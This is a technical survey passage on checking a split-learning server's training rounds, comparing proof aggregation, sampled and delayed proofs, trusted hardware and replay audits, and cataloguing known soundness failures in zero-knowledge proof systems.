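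Aggregation combines many proofs into one. The prover can use recursion, as in Kaizen, or fold the statements together first and prove the combined one. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the proof for one step is 220 KB and a laptop checks it in 7.6 milliseconds. Without aggregation, the proofs for 10,000 steps would total 2.2 GB and take 76 seconds to check. The aggregated proof is 2.6 MB and takes 132 milliseconds. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses recursion to get constant-size proofs with no trusted setup.

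The server still has to prove every step before it can aggregate, and aggregating adds work. For Sable, a second proof would have to cover the verifier's 4.2 million hash computations. At the 2.8 microseconds each that Solberg measured for the constraints, this would add about 12 seconds to the 92.5, not counting the other checks. A client in split learning also can't wait for the end of an epoch, because it uses each gradient immediately. Aggregation across rounds mostly helps auditors and clients that have missed rounds. Within a round, aggregation can combine the proofs of separate layers, but there is less to gain, since *NanoZK* reports about 22 milliseconds for checking 12 layers one after another.

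### What the client has to read

Reported proof sizes and checking times usually come from settings with short public inputs. In split learning, the public inputs are the messages the client and server exchange. A batch of 32 with 4,096 activations per example has 131,072 values, and the returned gradient has as many, so a proof in the basic variant has 262,144 public inputs. The U-shaped variant adds the server's output and its gradient.

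In Groth16, the verifier checks one equation for a proof $(\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3)$:

$$e(\pi_1, \pi_2) = e(\alpha, \beta)\cdot e\Big(K_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{X} x_i K_i,\; \gamma\Big)\cdot e(\pi_3, \delta).$$

Here $e$ is a pairing, which combines two elliptic-curve points into one value, and $x_i$ are the public inputs. The points $\alpha, \beta, \gamma, \delta$ and $K_i$ belong to the verification key. The number of pairings is fixed, but the sum requires one curve-point multiplication for every public input. At 0.05 milliseconds per multiplication, a typical time for one processor core, 262,144 terms take 13 seconds. Algorithms that process many terms together reduce this to around a second, or less if the client takes advantage of quantized activations being short numbers. The key also needs a point for every public input, which takes up about 8 MB.

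Split learning sends far more values for language models. A model with 4,096 activations per token produces 8.4 million values for 2,048 tokens, and the gradient doubles that number. Multiplying the elliptic-curve points one at a time would take 14 minutes.

Hashing moves this work to the server. The client hashes the messages it sent and received, and the hash becomes the only public input. The values move into the witness, and the circuit recomputes the hash from them. With SHA-256, the client computes the hash in about a millisecond, but the circuit needs close to 30,000 constraints for every 64 bytes. At two bytes per value, the total is roughly 250 million constraints, nearly 300 times as many as the matrix checks for the 512-unit layer. Poseidon, which is designed for circuits, takes around 240 constraints for two field elements. If each element holds 15 values, the circuit needs about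 2 million constraints in total. The client then takes longer, perhaps a tenth of a second, because Poseidon is slow on an ordinary processor.

A polynomial commitment avoids the hash inside the circuit, but the client must check that the commitment contains its own activations. Recomputing the commitment would again take one curve multiplication per value. Instead, the server can open the commitment at a random point while the client evaluates its own values there and compares the results, which takes only a few field multiplications per value. PLONK and sum-check verifiers handle public inputs in much the same way, so 262,144 values add some tens of milliseconds at most. The random point must depend on the messages, so both sides hash them outside the circuit with a fast hash.

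This makes Groth16 a poor choice for sending whole batches as public inputs, despite its tiny proofs. If the server uses recursion, the hash has to go back into the circuit, because the second proof must cover everything the verifier does, including reading the messages.

### The break-even test

Checking is worthwhile as a way to save work only if it takes less time than the work itself:

$$T_{\text{check}} + T_{\text{download}} < T_{\text{server partition, run by the client}}.$$

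Merbaum and colleagues state this condition for a single matrix-vector product, which a client can always compute itself. Their check, which does not use a SNARK, took 7.27 milliseconds for a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, compared with 135.12 milliseconds to compute the product. The time to check grows in proportion to the number of rows, and the time to compute grows with the square of that number. By that scaling, checking is no longer faster than computing once the matrix is as small as about 900 rows.

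For small networks, checking a proof often saves the client little or no time over redoing the server's computation. In ZKSL's VGG11 experiment with a batch of two images, the server's part of a round took about 66 million operations. A processor running at a modest 10 billion operations per second would finish them in 6.6 milliseconds, and checking the proof took 5 to 7. With 32 images, the computation would take about 0.1 seconds and the check only slightly longer than before, so the client would save time, but the server would have far more to prove. In the logistic regression of Garg and colleagues, checking takes 26.5 seconds and training takes one. Their verifier cannot train the model itself because it doesn't have the data, but a split-learning client has the activations, which are the input to the server's computation.

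For a large network, whether checking is faster than running the step depends on the client's hardware. Checking a LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens takes 39.7 seconds. Liao and colleagues' own ratio of proving time to plain step time is about 1,000, which implies that the plain step takes roughly a quarter of a second. That is plausible, and a client with the same card would still spend about 160 times as long checking the step as running it. Xia and colleagues put the ratio at 11,100, which implies a plain step of 0.023 seconds. That can't be right for the whole model, because the forward pass alone needs about 29 trillion operations and the card's peak is 312 trillion per second.

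A laptop without such a card might need a few minutes for the step, so checking the proof could be faster there. However, the 39.7 seconds for checking were measured on a server with 192 processor cores, and the laptop would take longer. The proofs in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* take only 7.6 milliseconds to check, far less than the step. But the batches in that system are hidden behind a commitment, and a split-learning client would also have to process 16.8 million values from its own messages, which would take longer than checking the proof.

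Checking Sable's proof for a model with 32 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens takes 19 seconds on one core, and downloading it takes another 11 seconds at 100 megabits per second. The graphics card that made the proof can compute the same tokens in about 2 seconds, so a client with the same card saves no time by checking. On one processor core doing 100 billion multiplications per second, the same computation would take about 22 minutes, more than 40 times as long as downloading and checking the proof.

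Besides speed, memory and access to the weights limit whether a client can run the partition locally. Merbaum and colleagues ran a 32-billion-parameter model on a laptop whose 30 GB of memory could not hold it, and a 128-token answer took close to an hour. If the server keeps its weights secret, the client can't run the partition on any hardware.

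## Cheaper checks

A client is best protected if it waits for a succinct proof before using each gradient, but the server then has to prove every round while training stalls. Some methods reduce this overhead by postponing the proofs, proving only some rounds, or using longer proofs that take less work to make. Others use no proofs and rely on a chip maker, a second server, or the client's own recomputation.

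### Delaying the proofs

In ZKSL, training can continue while the provers work. Each party immediately sends its results, with commitments to the values behind them, and queues the proof. The parties exchange and check proofs during training, which can run at most $K$ rounds (the window) ahead of the checked proofs. If a proof fails, they go back up to $K$ rounds and repeat the work.

Zheng and colleagues timed this with LeNet on graphics cards. A round took 2.75 seconds without delay, 1.39 seconds with $K = 1$ and 1.27 seconds with $K = 2$.

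Delay removes waiting, but the server still does the same amount of proving. In ZKSL's LeNet timings, the client's proofs take 0.96 seconds per round and the server's take 1.48, so much of the gain probably comes from both sides proving at the same time. If only the server proved, delay would shorten a round from about 1.9 seconds to about 1.5, because the server's proving could overlap only with the 0.4 seconds spent computing and sending data.

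More machines would shorten rounds further. Because the commitments fix the inputs of each proof, the server can prove several rounds at once, but the window must then cover all the rounds in progress. In Liao and colleagues' LoRA system, a proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step, so the server would need about 1,000 provers and a window of about 1,000 rounds to train at full speed.

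The hijacking attack of Pasquini and colleagues also needed roughly that many rounds to reconstruct handwritten digits. With $K = 2$, a hijacker can move the client's layers only two steps before a proof is due. A client should still keep the window far below 1,000, because inferring a single attribute takes fewer rounds than reconstructing a whole image. A server might also try fewer, larger steps, which the client can limit by capping the size of the gradients it accepts.

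Rolling back restores the weights, but the server keeps the activations it has received since then and anything it trained on them. If the client then repeats the rounds, as ZKSL's algorithm prescribes, a dishonest server gets more activations each time. An honest server's proofs fail only when something breaks, so a client should find out why a proof failed before it continues.

Rollback also can't undo decisions, such as a lender's refusal of a loan because of an unproved prediction. And when clients take turns, the next client may have already trained on the affected layers, in which case it has to roll back too.

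### Proving a random sample

A server can save far more by proving only some of the rounds, provided it cannot predict which ones. It commits to its weights and sends its results in every round, and the client then decides at random whether to demand a proof. If the client picks each round with probability $p$ and the server cheats in $k$ rounds, the client catches it with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

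At a sampling rate of 1%, this gives:

| Dishonest rounds | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching the server | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) also calculate detection probabilities for a fixed-size sample in *ReplayAudit*, a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning. An auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of catching a bad step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of catching at least one if there are ten.

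Proving only a 1% sample of the 30,000 LeNet rounds in one pass through MNIST would cut the server's proving time from about 12 hours to under 8 minutes.

The server must commit before the client chooses what to check. *NanoZK* states this condition for checking a sample of a model's layers. Its verifier can check the proofs of only a few layers, but it will then miss tampering in the others, even if the chain of hashes between layers is valid.

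An auditor of outsourced training can choose which rounds to check at the end and reject a bad model. A split-learning client should decide at random after each round whether to check it, because by the end of training a hijacker would already have the client's data. If the client checks each round with 1% probability, a server that hijacks from the start has a 37% chance of going undetected for 100 rounds, a 0.7% chance for 500 and a 0.004% chance for 1,000.

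Sampling does not reduce the number of commitments. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing the weights and optimiser state on an ordinary processor takes about 2.5 seconds for a language model with a billion parameters and 15 seconds for one with 8 billion. The circuit for a sampled round must recompute that hash, which takes a lot of computation, but the server does this in only one round out of a hundred.

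The more serious drawback is that the client cannot trace the weights through unproved rounds. Suppose the client picks rounds 40 and 170. Each proof ties the state before the round to the state after it, as the step proofs in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* do with hashes. The client therefore knows that the server updated the weights correctly in those two rounds, but not where the weights at the start of round 40 came from. The server could have swapped in another model in round 39 and committed to it, and every later proof would still pass if the server ran the later rounds correctly.

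Xia and colleagues point out that a corrupted state can pass through later steps in this way without invalidating any of them. Only a proof of round 39 would expose the swap, and a 1% sample misses that round 99% of the time.

Sampling is therefore effective against a server that must cheat often, such as a hijacker or one that skips updates to save money. It offers little protection against a server that trains a backdoor elsewhere and installs it once. Making the server forfeit a deposit after a failed proof could discourage this, but at a 1% sampling rate the deposit would have to exceed 99 times the server's potential gain.

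### Interactive proofs and ZORRO

A proof takes less work to make if it does not have to be short. *ZORRO*, presented at the security conference CCS in 2025, uses such proofs to protect split learning from malicious clients. When clients take turns, a malicious client could pass on layers with a backdoor, so each client has to check the layers for signs of a backdoor and prove that it ran the check.

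Each client receives three recent versions of the client layers and a pointer to the one that looks safest. It trains from that version, adds the result to the list and gives each of the four a risk score. It then drops the version with the highest score and points the next client to the one with the lowest.

To compute the score, the client arranges the change in weights as a square matrix $M$, applies a discrete cosine transform to separate slow variation across the matrix from fast variation, and sums the absolute values in the slow part. The reasoning is that a backdoor causes large changes in the slow part because it contradicts what the model has already learned. A weighting factor of 0.7 favours the newest version and penalises the oldest, so that training keeps progressing.

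The circuit checks the following:

1. The hidden weights match hashes that the server already holds.
2. The transform $D = C M C^{\top}$ is correct, where $C$ is a fixed matrix.
3. The scores follow from the transformed values.
4. The stated best and worst scores are the minimum and the maximum.

The circuit verifies the transform with Freivalds' check, which compares $Dr$ with $C(M(C^{\top}r))$ for a random vector $r$ from the verifier. This was about 100 times faster than computing the transform in the circuit.

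The proofs rely on vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), a protocol that gives the two sides matching random numbers. For every value $x$ in the circuit, the prover holds a tag $m$ and the verifier holds a key $k$ such that

$$m = k + \Delta x,$$

where $\Delta$ is a secret number that the verifier keeps for the whole proof. Take the small field with 101 elements, with $\Delta = 7$, $k = 20$ and $x = 3$. The tag is 41. To pretend that $x$ is 4, the prover would need the tag 48, which it can't work out without knowing $\Delta$. Adding two tags gives a valid tag for the sum, so additions need no messages. Multiplications do, so the traffic and the verifier's work both grow with the circuit.

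Anyone who knows $\Delta$ can forge tags, so a proof convinces only the verifier who chose $\Delta$. A ZORRO client therefore proves its work to the next client and to the server in parallel, which prevents a dishonest next client from hiding the prover's cheating or rejecting a valid proof.

The abstract gives a backdoor success rate below 6%. This holds for five of the six data sets in the main test, including CIFAR-10, where the defence cut the rate from 93.3% to 4.5%. On MNIST the average was 37%. The paper attributes this to one of the three runs, in which the defence had removed every poisoned version but a clean model happened to give marked inputs the attacker's chosen label. This is plausible, but three runs are too few to rule out other causes.

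The extra time stayed under 10 seconds for a million client-side weights, and the traffic stayed under 200 MB for up to 10 million. In the largest network tested, the proof needed 943 MB of memory, about as much as split learning itself used on a Raspberry Pi. The timings come from a server processor with up to 100 threads, and a Raspberry Pi would take longer.

ZORRO assumes that the server follows the protocol, and it proves only the check, not the client's training. A server could use the same kind of proof in the other direction, to convince a client of the forward, backward and update relations. Only one client needs to believe a given gradient, and the two sides exchange messages anyway. The tags on the new weights would stay valid in the next round, so the server would not have to commit to them again each round.

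The server has much more to prove than a client does. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ZORRO's clients hold 14,666 weights and the server holds 11.2 million. A ZORRO client makes one proof per turn, whereas the server would need one for every training round. At 200 MB per proof, which is probably optimistic for a full training step, the server would send 2 terabytes over 10,000 rounds. The client's work would also be proportional to the size of the whole circuit. With several clients, each would have its own $\Delta$ and would need its own proof of every round, including rounds on other clients' data. A client also couldn't use a proof as evidence against the server, because it could have forged the proof itself. Interactive proofs are therefore most promising for a single client with a fast connection and a small server partition.

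### Trusted hardware

A client doesn't need proofs if it trusts the maker of the server's chips. Some processors can run a virtual machine in a trusted execution environment, where the server's owner can neither read nor alter its memory. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The client compares this hash with that of the agreed training program. If they match, it opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend the protection to computation on the GPU.

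This works with ordinary floating-point code and keeps the weights secret. Unlike a proof, it also hides the cut activations from the server's owner.

The measured overhead of confidential computing is small. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that it slowed language-model inference on NVIDIA's H100 by 4–8%, and by less with larger batches and inputs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured an overhead of 1–3% for inference on the newer B200 and 10–13% for training on eight cards. Poor configuration raised the inference overhead to 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, but their tests compared the same machine with protection on and off.

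The training overhead comes from encrypting traffic between the cards, so a server partition that fits on one card might have less overhead. Under encryption, data moves between processor and card at about 10 GB per second, so a 4 MB batch of activations takes about 0.4 milliseconds to transfer.

Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed security. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for certifying properties of generative models, lists the processor, Intel's module for isolating virtual machines, and the graphics card as components that such a design has to trust. That trust is hard to justify in split learning, because the suspected cheater owns the machine and can open it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, cites two attacks published that year, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory.

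Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's first generation of these processors that extracts the secret seed used to derive the signing keys. A server with that seed could sign a report for software it isn't running, and the client would not notice.

### A second server and a referee

The client can also give the same work to two servers and compare their answers. Arun and colleagues show that the client then gets the correct result if at least one server is honest, even if it doesn't know in advance which one.

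In split learning, the client can compare the two servers' gradients in every round. If they differ, each server sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that round. The client finds the first operation on which the servers disagree and recomputes only that one. In *Verde*, this takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. In a dispute over a long training run, the referee must first use checkpoints to find the round where the servers diverged, but a client that compares every round can skip this step.

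The servers have to produce identical bits, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library that adds floating-point numbers in a fixed order. It lengthened training of a billion-parameter Llama model by 67% on an A100 graphics card and by 374% on the older T4. Two servers with A100 cards would therefore together do about 3.3 times the work of ordinary training. Arun and colleagues estimate that proofs take more than 10,000 times the original computation. The 2026 inference provers take less than 100 times, but proofs of training still take much longer.

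The guarantee fails if the two servers collude, or if both rent machines from the same dishonest data centre. The client also has to send its activations to two parties, and the model's owner has to share the weights with the second server.

*TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2025) needs only one server in the normal case. It accepts a result unless someone challenges it within a set time. The challenger reruns the model, and the two sides narrow the dispute down to one operation. Small rounding differences count as agreement, so the servers can use ordinary GPU code. The extra delay is 0.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model. But the challenger needs public weights and about as much computing power as the server, which split-learning clients usually lack. The system also covers only inference. In training, a client that uses a gradient before the challenge period ends takes the same risk as with a delayed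 proof.

### Direct checks on known weights

If the client is allowed to see the weights, it can run Freivalds' check itself, without a circuit. The server sends the inputs and outputs of every layer, and the client checks the matrix products and recomputes simple steps such as ReLU.

It doesn't even have to keep the weights. Before training, it picks a secret random vector $r$ and computes $v = r^{\top}W$ for each weight matrix. It can then check $A = WZ$ by testing whether $r^{\top}A = vZ$. For the 512-unit layer and a batch of 32, this takes 32,768 multiplications instead of 8.4 million. When the weights change by $-\eta\,\Delta_g Z^{\top}$, where $\Delta_g$ holds the averaged gradients at the layer's outputs, the client updates its vector:

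$$v' = v - \eta\,(r^{\top}\Delta_g)\,Z^{\top}.$$

In the two-unit layer, $r = (1, 1)$ gives $v = (3, 3)$. Round 1 had $z = (3, 1)$, a gradient of $(0, 2)$ and a learning rate of 0.5, so $v' = (3, 3) - (3, 1) = (0, 2)$. Adding the two rows of the new matrix, $(2, -1)$ and $(-2, 3)$, also gives $(0, 2)$. The backward pass needs a second vector, $Ws$ for a secret $s$, which the client can update in the same way.

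This method needs exact arithmetic. If the server rounds its new weights, the client must either receive the rounding errors, one per weight, or accept small differences, which a dishonest server can exploit. The client must also receive the values passed between all the layers. For a 32-layer language model with 4,096 activations per token and an input of 2,048 tokens, these values take up at least a gigabyte per round. With several clients, each would also need the values computed from the other clients' data.

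A client can instead recompute randomly chosen rounds in full. The server commits to its weights in every round. When a round is chosen, the server opens that commitment by sending the weights, about 45 MB for ResNet-18's server partition, and the client repeats the server's work on its own batch. A client whose hardware is 100 times slower than the server's could repeat 1% of the rounds in about the time that training takes. With several clients, each may check only a few rounds, because the weights from two successive rounds can reveal another client's activations.

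Replay can also reduce the risk from unchecked rounds. In ReplayAudit, the auditor repeats every step from the last checkpoint stored before the selected step up to that step, so it also catches errors in between. With checkpoints every 20 steps and a sample of 10 steps out of 200, it would catch a single bad step with a probability of 66% if the step is at the start of an interval, but only 5% if it is at the end. The auditor would have to repeat about half of the training.

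To find bad steps with fewer replays, Xia and colleagues sample more heavily where the loss or the size of the weight updates looks unusual. Compared with uniform sampling, this shortened audits by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. In a test with skipped updates, which rarely stood out, the audit took 38% longer. Their replays reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit, so any difference counts as an error.

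Different graphics cards usually give slightly different results for the same computation. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, have a committee replay random stretches of training and accept gradient differences up to a limit measured on honest runs. This added 14.3% to the computation, and none of the five kinds of attack they tested succeeded. The design requires an honest majority on the committee and does not cover tampering with the optimiser's state. It also provides no privacy for the stretches being checked, so in split learning the committee members would see the clients' activations.

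The table compares the methods for a client that wants to check a server's training rounds.

| Method | What the client relies on, besides cryptography | Measured overhead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed proofs | nothing more | LeNet rounds of 1.27–1.39 s, against 2.75 s without delay | up to $K$ rounds run unchecked |
| Sampled proofs | the server cannot predict the sample | not measured for split learning; about 1% of the proving at a 1% rate, plus all commitments | a single dishonest round usually passes |
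| Interactive proofs | nothing more | under 10 s for a million weights in ZORRO, which proves a simpler task | traffic and the client's work grow with the circuit |
| Trusted hardware | the chip maker, and a server that can't break into its own machine | 1–8% for inference, 10–13% for training on eight cards | a successful break-in is invisible |
| Two servers and a referee | at least one honest server | about 3.3 times the work on an A100 | both servers see the activations |
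| Freivalds' check by the client | access to the starting weights | not measured for training | the server must send the values between all layers |
| Replay of random rounds | access to the weights, or a committee with an honest majority | 14.3% in OVIG | whoever checks sees weights and activations |

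## How a wrong result could still pass

Whether the server proves every round or only a sample, immediately or after a delay, the client relies on the soundness of the proof system. Soundness depends on the setup, the verification key, the circuit, the software and the hardness of some mathematical problems. If any of these fails, a server may be able to make an accepting proof for a gradient it invented, and the client could not tell that round from an honest one.

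### The setup secret

Anyone who knows the trapdoor of a Groth16 or PLONK setup can forge proofs. With KZG, PLONK's usual commitment scheme, they can also swap the committed weights for others without changing the commitment. KZG encodes a list of numbers as a polynomial and commits to its value at a secret point $\tau$. Suppose $\tau = 5$ and the server commits to the weights 2 and 3, encoded as $2 + 3X$, which equals 17 at that point. The polynomial $7 + 2X$ also equals 17 there, so a server that knows $\tau$ can later claim that it committed to 7 and 2. The commitments that link one training round to the next then no longer bind the server to the weights it used.

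Alaa and colleagues have a trusted entity run the setup. Parties that distrust each other can run a ceremony instead, in which each participant in turn multiplies the secret by a random number and then deletes that number. If the server starts with 5 and the client multiplies by 8, the secret becomes 40, but neither knows it, because each sees only curve points that hide the other's number. The secret stays unknown as long as one participant is honest, so a client that takes part is safe. Zheng and colleagues, whose system uses KZG, assume the server may collude with any of the clients, so each client in their system should take part in the ceremony.

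Groth16's ceremony has a second phase that the parties must repeat for each circuit. In this phase, each participant multiplies roughly two curve points per constraint. With ten million constraints and 0.05 milliseconds per multiplication, this takes a client about 17 minutes on one processor core.

A sole client can more simply run the whole setup alone. It could then forge proofs, but it would deceive only itself. An auditor could not rely on the proofs, because the client could have forged them. The server still has to check that the keys are well formed, since a malformed proving key could make the server's proofs leak the weights.

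Two projects that skipped the second phase lost control of their funds in early 2026. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* calls these the first known exploits against live zero-knowledge circuits. The last two factors in the equation that a Groth16 verifier checks are $e(K_0 + \sum_i x_i K_i, \gamma)$, which contains the public inputs, and $e(\pi_3, \delta)$. The popular tool snarkjs sets $\gamma$ and $\delta$ to the same placeholder until somebody contributes to the second phase. If nobody does, a forger can make these two factors cancel by choosing $\pi_3 = -(K_0 + \sum_i x_i K_i)$, which leaves $e(\pi_1, \pi_2) = e(\alpha, \beta)$. The forger can then satisfy the equation for any public inputs by copying $\pi_1 = \alpha$ and $\pi_2 = \beta$ from the public key. Friendly hackers used this to move about $1.4 million out of the lottery Foom before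 a thief could. An attacker emptied the privacy pool Veil with 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ETH each.

In split learning, the same forgery would work for any gradient. The client can rule out this particular mistake by checking that $\gamma$ and $\delta$ differ.

### The verification key

An accepted proof shows only that the values satisfy the circuit encoded in the client's verification key. In the toy network $\hat{y} = w_s z$ with $w_s = 3$ and $z = y = 1$, the agreed loss $\frac{1}{2}(\hat{y} - y)^2$ gives a gradient of 6 with respect to $z$. If the server supplied a key for a circuit with the loss $|\hat{y} - y|$, it could prove a gradient of 3. It could also supply a key for a circuit that doesn't check the backward pass. The client could not detect either substitution by reading the key, which is a list of curve points.

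The client therefore has to derive the key or check how others derived it. With PLONK, the circuit and the universal parameters determine the key, so anyone can compile the published circuit and compare the keys. With Groth16, the key also depends on random numbers from the participants in the setup ceremony, so the client has to check the ceremony's record against the circuit. Either check takes memory proportional to the size of the circuit, which a client with weak hardware may not have. For an open-source circuit, several independent parties could run the check once and publish a hash of the key.

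The verifier's software also has to use the key correctly. PLONK's selector columns determine which operation each row of the table must satisfy, and the key contains commitments to these columns. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (2026) describes a verifier used on the Dusk blockchain that took four selector values from the proof and never checked them against the commitments. A prover could in effect rewrite the circuit and prove arbitrary false statements.

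### Missing constraints

Even with the right key, the circuit may accept false results. The auditing firm zkSecurity found a faulty sign test, described in *Underconstrained Comparison Can Be Exploited to Drain Funds*. The prover supplies some bits, the circuit assembles them into a number in the allowed range, and it treats $x$ as non-negative if that number equals $x$ and as negative otherwise. A prover can therefore make a non-negative $x$ count as negative by deliberately supplying the wrong bits. In a ReLU, this would let the prover replace a positive activation with zero.

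In the two-unit layer, the second unit's input is 7. A server that supplies the bits of 5 makes the circuit treat 7 as negative, so the layer returns $(0, 0)$ instead of $(0, 7)$ and the gradient $(0, 0)$ instead of $(2, 8)$. The server can only switch positive units off this way, not negative ones on. In a layer with 512 units, it could still pick the combination that suits it best, as it could with dropout. The ReLU circuit described earlier avoids the problem because its bits must add up to $a_j + 127$ whatever the sign of $a_j$.

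Training circuits have more places for such gaps. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, found one in a verifier for linear regression, where the gradient depends on the error (the prediction minus the label). The verifier did not check that the errors matched the labels, so a trainer could choose the errors. This has the same effect as the uncommitted labels in ZKSL's algorithm. Sharma added the missing check, but the protocol still has another gap. It commits to the training data once by columns and once by rows, and does not prove that both commitments hold the same data.

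Developers also have a reason to remove constraints, since doing so can shorten proving. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines inference circuits from two machine-learning provers, EZKL and zkml. Each building block includes its own range checks, and neighbouring blocks often make some of them redundant. Removing these shortened proving by 33.4% on average. But a check can be redundant only as long as another stays. If a circuit requires $x + y = 10$ and restricts both numbers to the range from 0 to 10, either range check can be removed. If both are removed, $x = -5$ and $y = 15$ pass. The tool therefore removes checks one at a time, each only after confirming that the remaining constraints still imply it.

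Most known missing-constraint bugs come from blockchains, where finding them pays. Veridise's *Lessons from the auditing trenches* reports that in the firm's last 100 audits, missing constraints were critical or high in severity more often than any other type of bug. One of the best-known cases was in RISC Zero, a system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly. According to Cantina's *The 2026 guide to securing ZKPs*, its circuit did not force two operands to be equal when an instruction read the same register twice. A prover could therefore use two values for one register, much as a server could use different intermediate values in the forward and backward passes. HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker* notes that this flaw could make the verifier accept a proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves remainder 0.

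Machine-learning provers have a much shorter public record, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, because little money has depended on them so far.

### Challenges computed from a hash

Most non-interactive proofs compute their random challenges, such as the vector $r$ in Freivalds' check, by hashing the earlier messages. This is called the Fiat–Shamir transformation. Groth16 does not need it, because its random point is part of the setup.

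The hash has to cover every value that the challenge is meant to test. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports six systems whose hash omitted some of these values: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Binius64 and Expander. Expander, a prover for general arithmetic circuits, left out the public inputs. In split learning, the public inputs include the returned gradient.

A server that can work out $r$ before it fixes the gradient can make a false gradient pass, as with the matrix product in Freivalds' check. If $r = (3, 1)$ and the verifier's check depends only on the gradient's product with $r$, then $(5, -1)$ passes in place of $(2, 8)$, since both give 14. In a message with a million values, the server could choose nearly all of them freely and use the rest to correct the total. A client that rejects values outside the agreed range would make this harder, but in a long message the server could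 spread the correction over many small changes.

The developers fixed all six systems between October 2025 and March 2026, and OtterSec says each fix took one or two lines of code. It blames the mistake partly on research papers, which usually describe the interactive protocol and leave developers to work out what to hash. Similar bugs have turned up elsewhere. Axiom, a company that builds proof systems, says its AI auditor found an unhashed value in two verifiers for the prover Stwo and forged a proof of a wrong multiplication. zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* describes a related flaw in Jolt, whose verifier accepted an intermediate claim without comparing it with the message that should have produced it.

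Hashing everything still leaves a theoretical gap. The usual security argument treats the hash function as a source of random answers, but a real hash function is a program that a circuit can run. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov used this to attack non-interactive GKR, the chain of sum-checks that Kaizen uses. As a simplified example, suppose a circuit's two outputs should be $(0, 0)$, and the verifier checks only that $o_1 + r\,o_2 = 0$, where $r$ is a hash of the prover's commitment to its witness. A circuit can recompute this commitment, hash it to get $r$, and output $(-r, 1)$, which passes the check although neither output is zero.

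The attack needs a circuit large and deep enough to compute the commitment and the hash, and an attacker who can influence how the circuit is written. Given any circuit and any desired output, the three researchers can construct a second circuit that computes the same function but for which a proof of that output passes verification. The client could not detect this by testing, because both circuits give the same results. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements?* calls the attack real but "wildly contrived". That seems fair, since the attack does not forge proofs for an ordinary circuit that somebody else wrote.

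The weakness is in the construction, so patching one program does not remove it. Switching to another hash function of similar size does not help either, because the attack can be adapted to any hash function. A split-learning client should not let the server write the circuit. It can also require a hash function that the circuit is too small or too shallow to compute, but this is difficult with recursion because the circuit has to include the verifier's hashing.

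A client that is already online could send the challenges itself instead of relying on a hash. The proof would then convince only that client, and a thousand exchanges at 20 milliseconds each would add 20 seconds to a round.

### Curves, fields and the number of checks

Groth16 and KZG are also secure only if nobody can compute the setup secret from the published curve points. Many systems use the curve BN254. Its designers aimed for 128 bits of security, but better algorithms published in 2016 lowered the usual estimate to about 100 bits. A machine that performed $10^{18}$ operations per second would take about 40,000 years to perform $2^{100}$. Computing the secret once would let an attacker forge every proof that uses that setup, so a long training run does not make this attack easier. The curve BLS12-381 offers roughly 120 bits, but its arithmetic is slower.

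A large quantum computer could extract the secret with Shor's algorithm. A client that checked its gradients before such a machine existed would be safe, but old proofs would no longer count as evidence unless a dated record showed that they were made before then. The server's weights would stay hidden, because Groth16's zero knowledge doesn't depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. Proofs built on hash functions have no such secret, and known quantum attacks weaken them much less.

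A false hash-based proof can pass if the verifier makes too few random checks. Drawing challenges from a field larger than 31 bits, as Solberg's system does, helps but is not enough, because the verifier must also check the commitments by opening them at random positions. If each opening exposes a false commitment with probability one half, 30 openings miss it about one time in a billion, and a server that tries a billion hashes per second could find a proof that passes in about a second. A hundred openings would reduce the chance to $2^{-100}$. Developers are tempted to use few openings because more make the proof longer, so the client should calculate the resulting security itself.

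### Audits and formal verification

The source code page for Zkonduit's prover, *EZKL*, lists an audit of version 21.0.0 by the security firm Trail of Bits, which took 11 weeks according to the firm's *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025). That audit does not cover later changes, and EZKL proves inference, so a training circuit built on it would need its own review. An audit can also leave out deployment. zkSecurity admits that its auditors could have missed the skipped setup phase because clients often do not share their deployment scripts, and says it will now insist on seeing them.

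Ordinary tests run an honest prover, so they reveal little about soundness. Veridise's *Ziren zkVM* (2025), an audit of a program prover, notes that the prover's test suite never tried a malicious execution. The Groth16 experiment on split learning has the same gap. A simple test would be to change one number in an accepted gradient and see whether verification fails. This would expose a circuit that ignores the gradient, but almost never a Fiat–Shamir bug, which an attacker exploits by solving an equation to find a false value that passes.

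Automated tools can search for missing constraints. In an audit of ZKsync's prover Airbender, Veridise (2026) combined random testing with Picus, a tool that checks whether a circuit's inputs uniquely determine its outputs. Veridise found that an omitted function call left arithmetic constraints unenforced. It also found that the verifier did not force successive proofs to use the same challenges. Layer-by-layer proofs of a network also depend on this kind of link between proofs.

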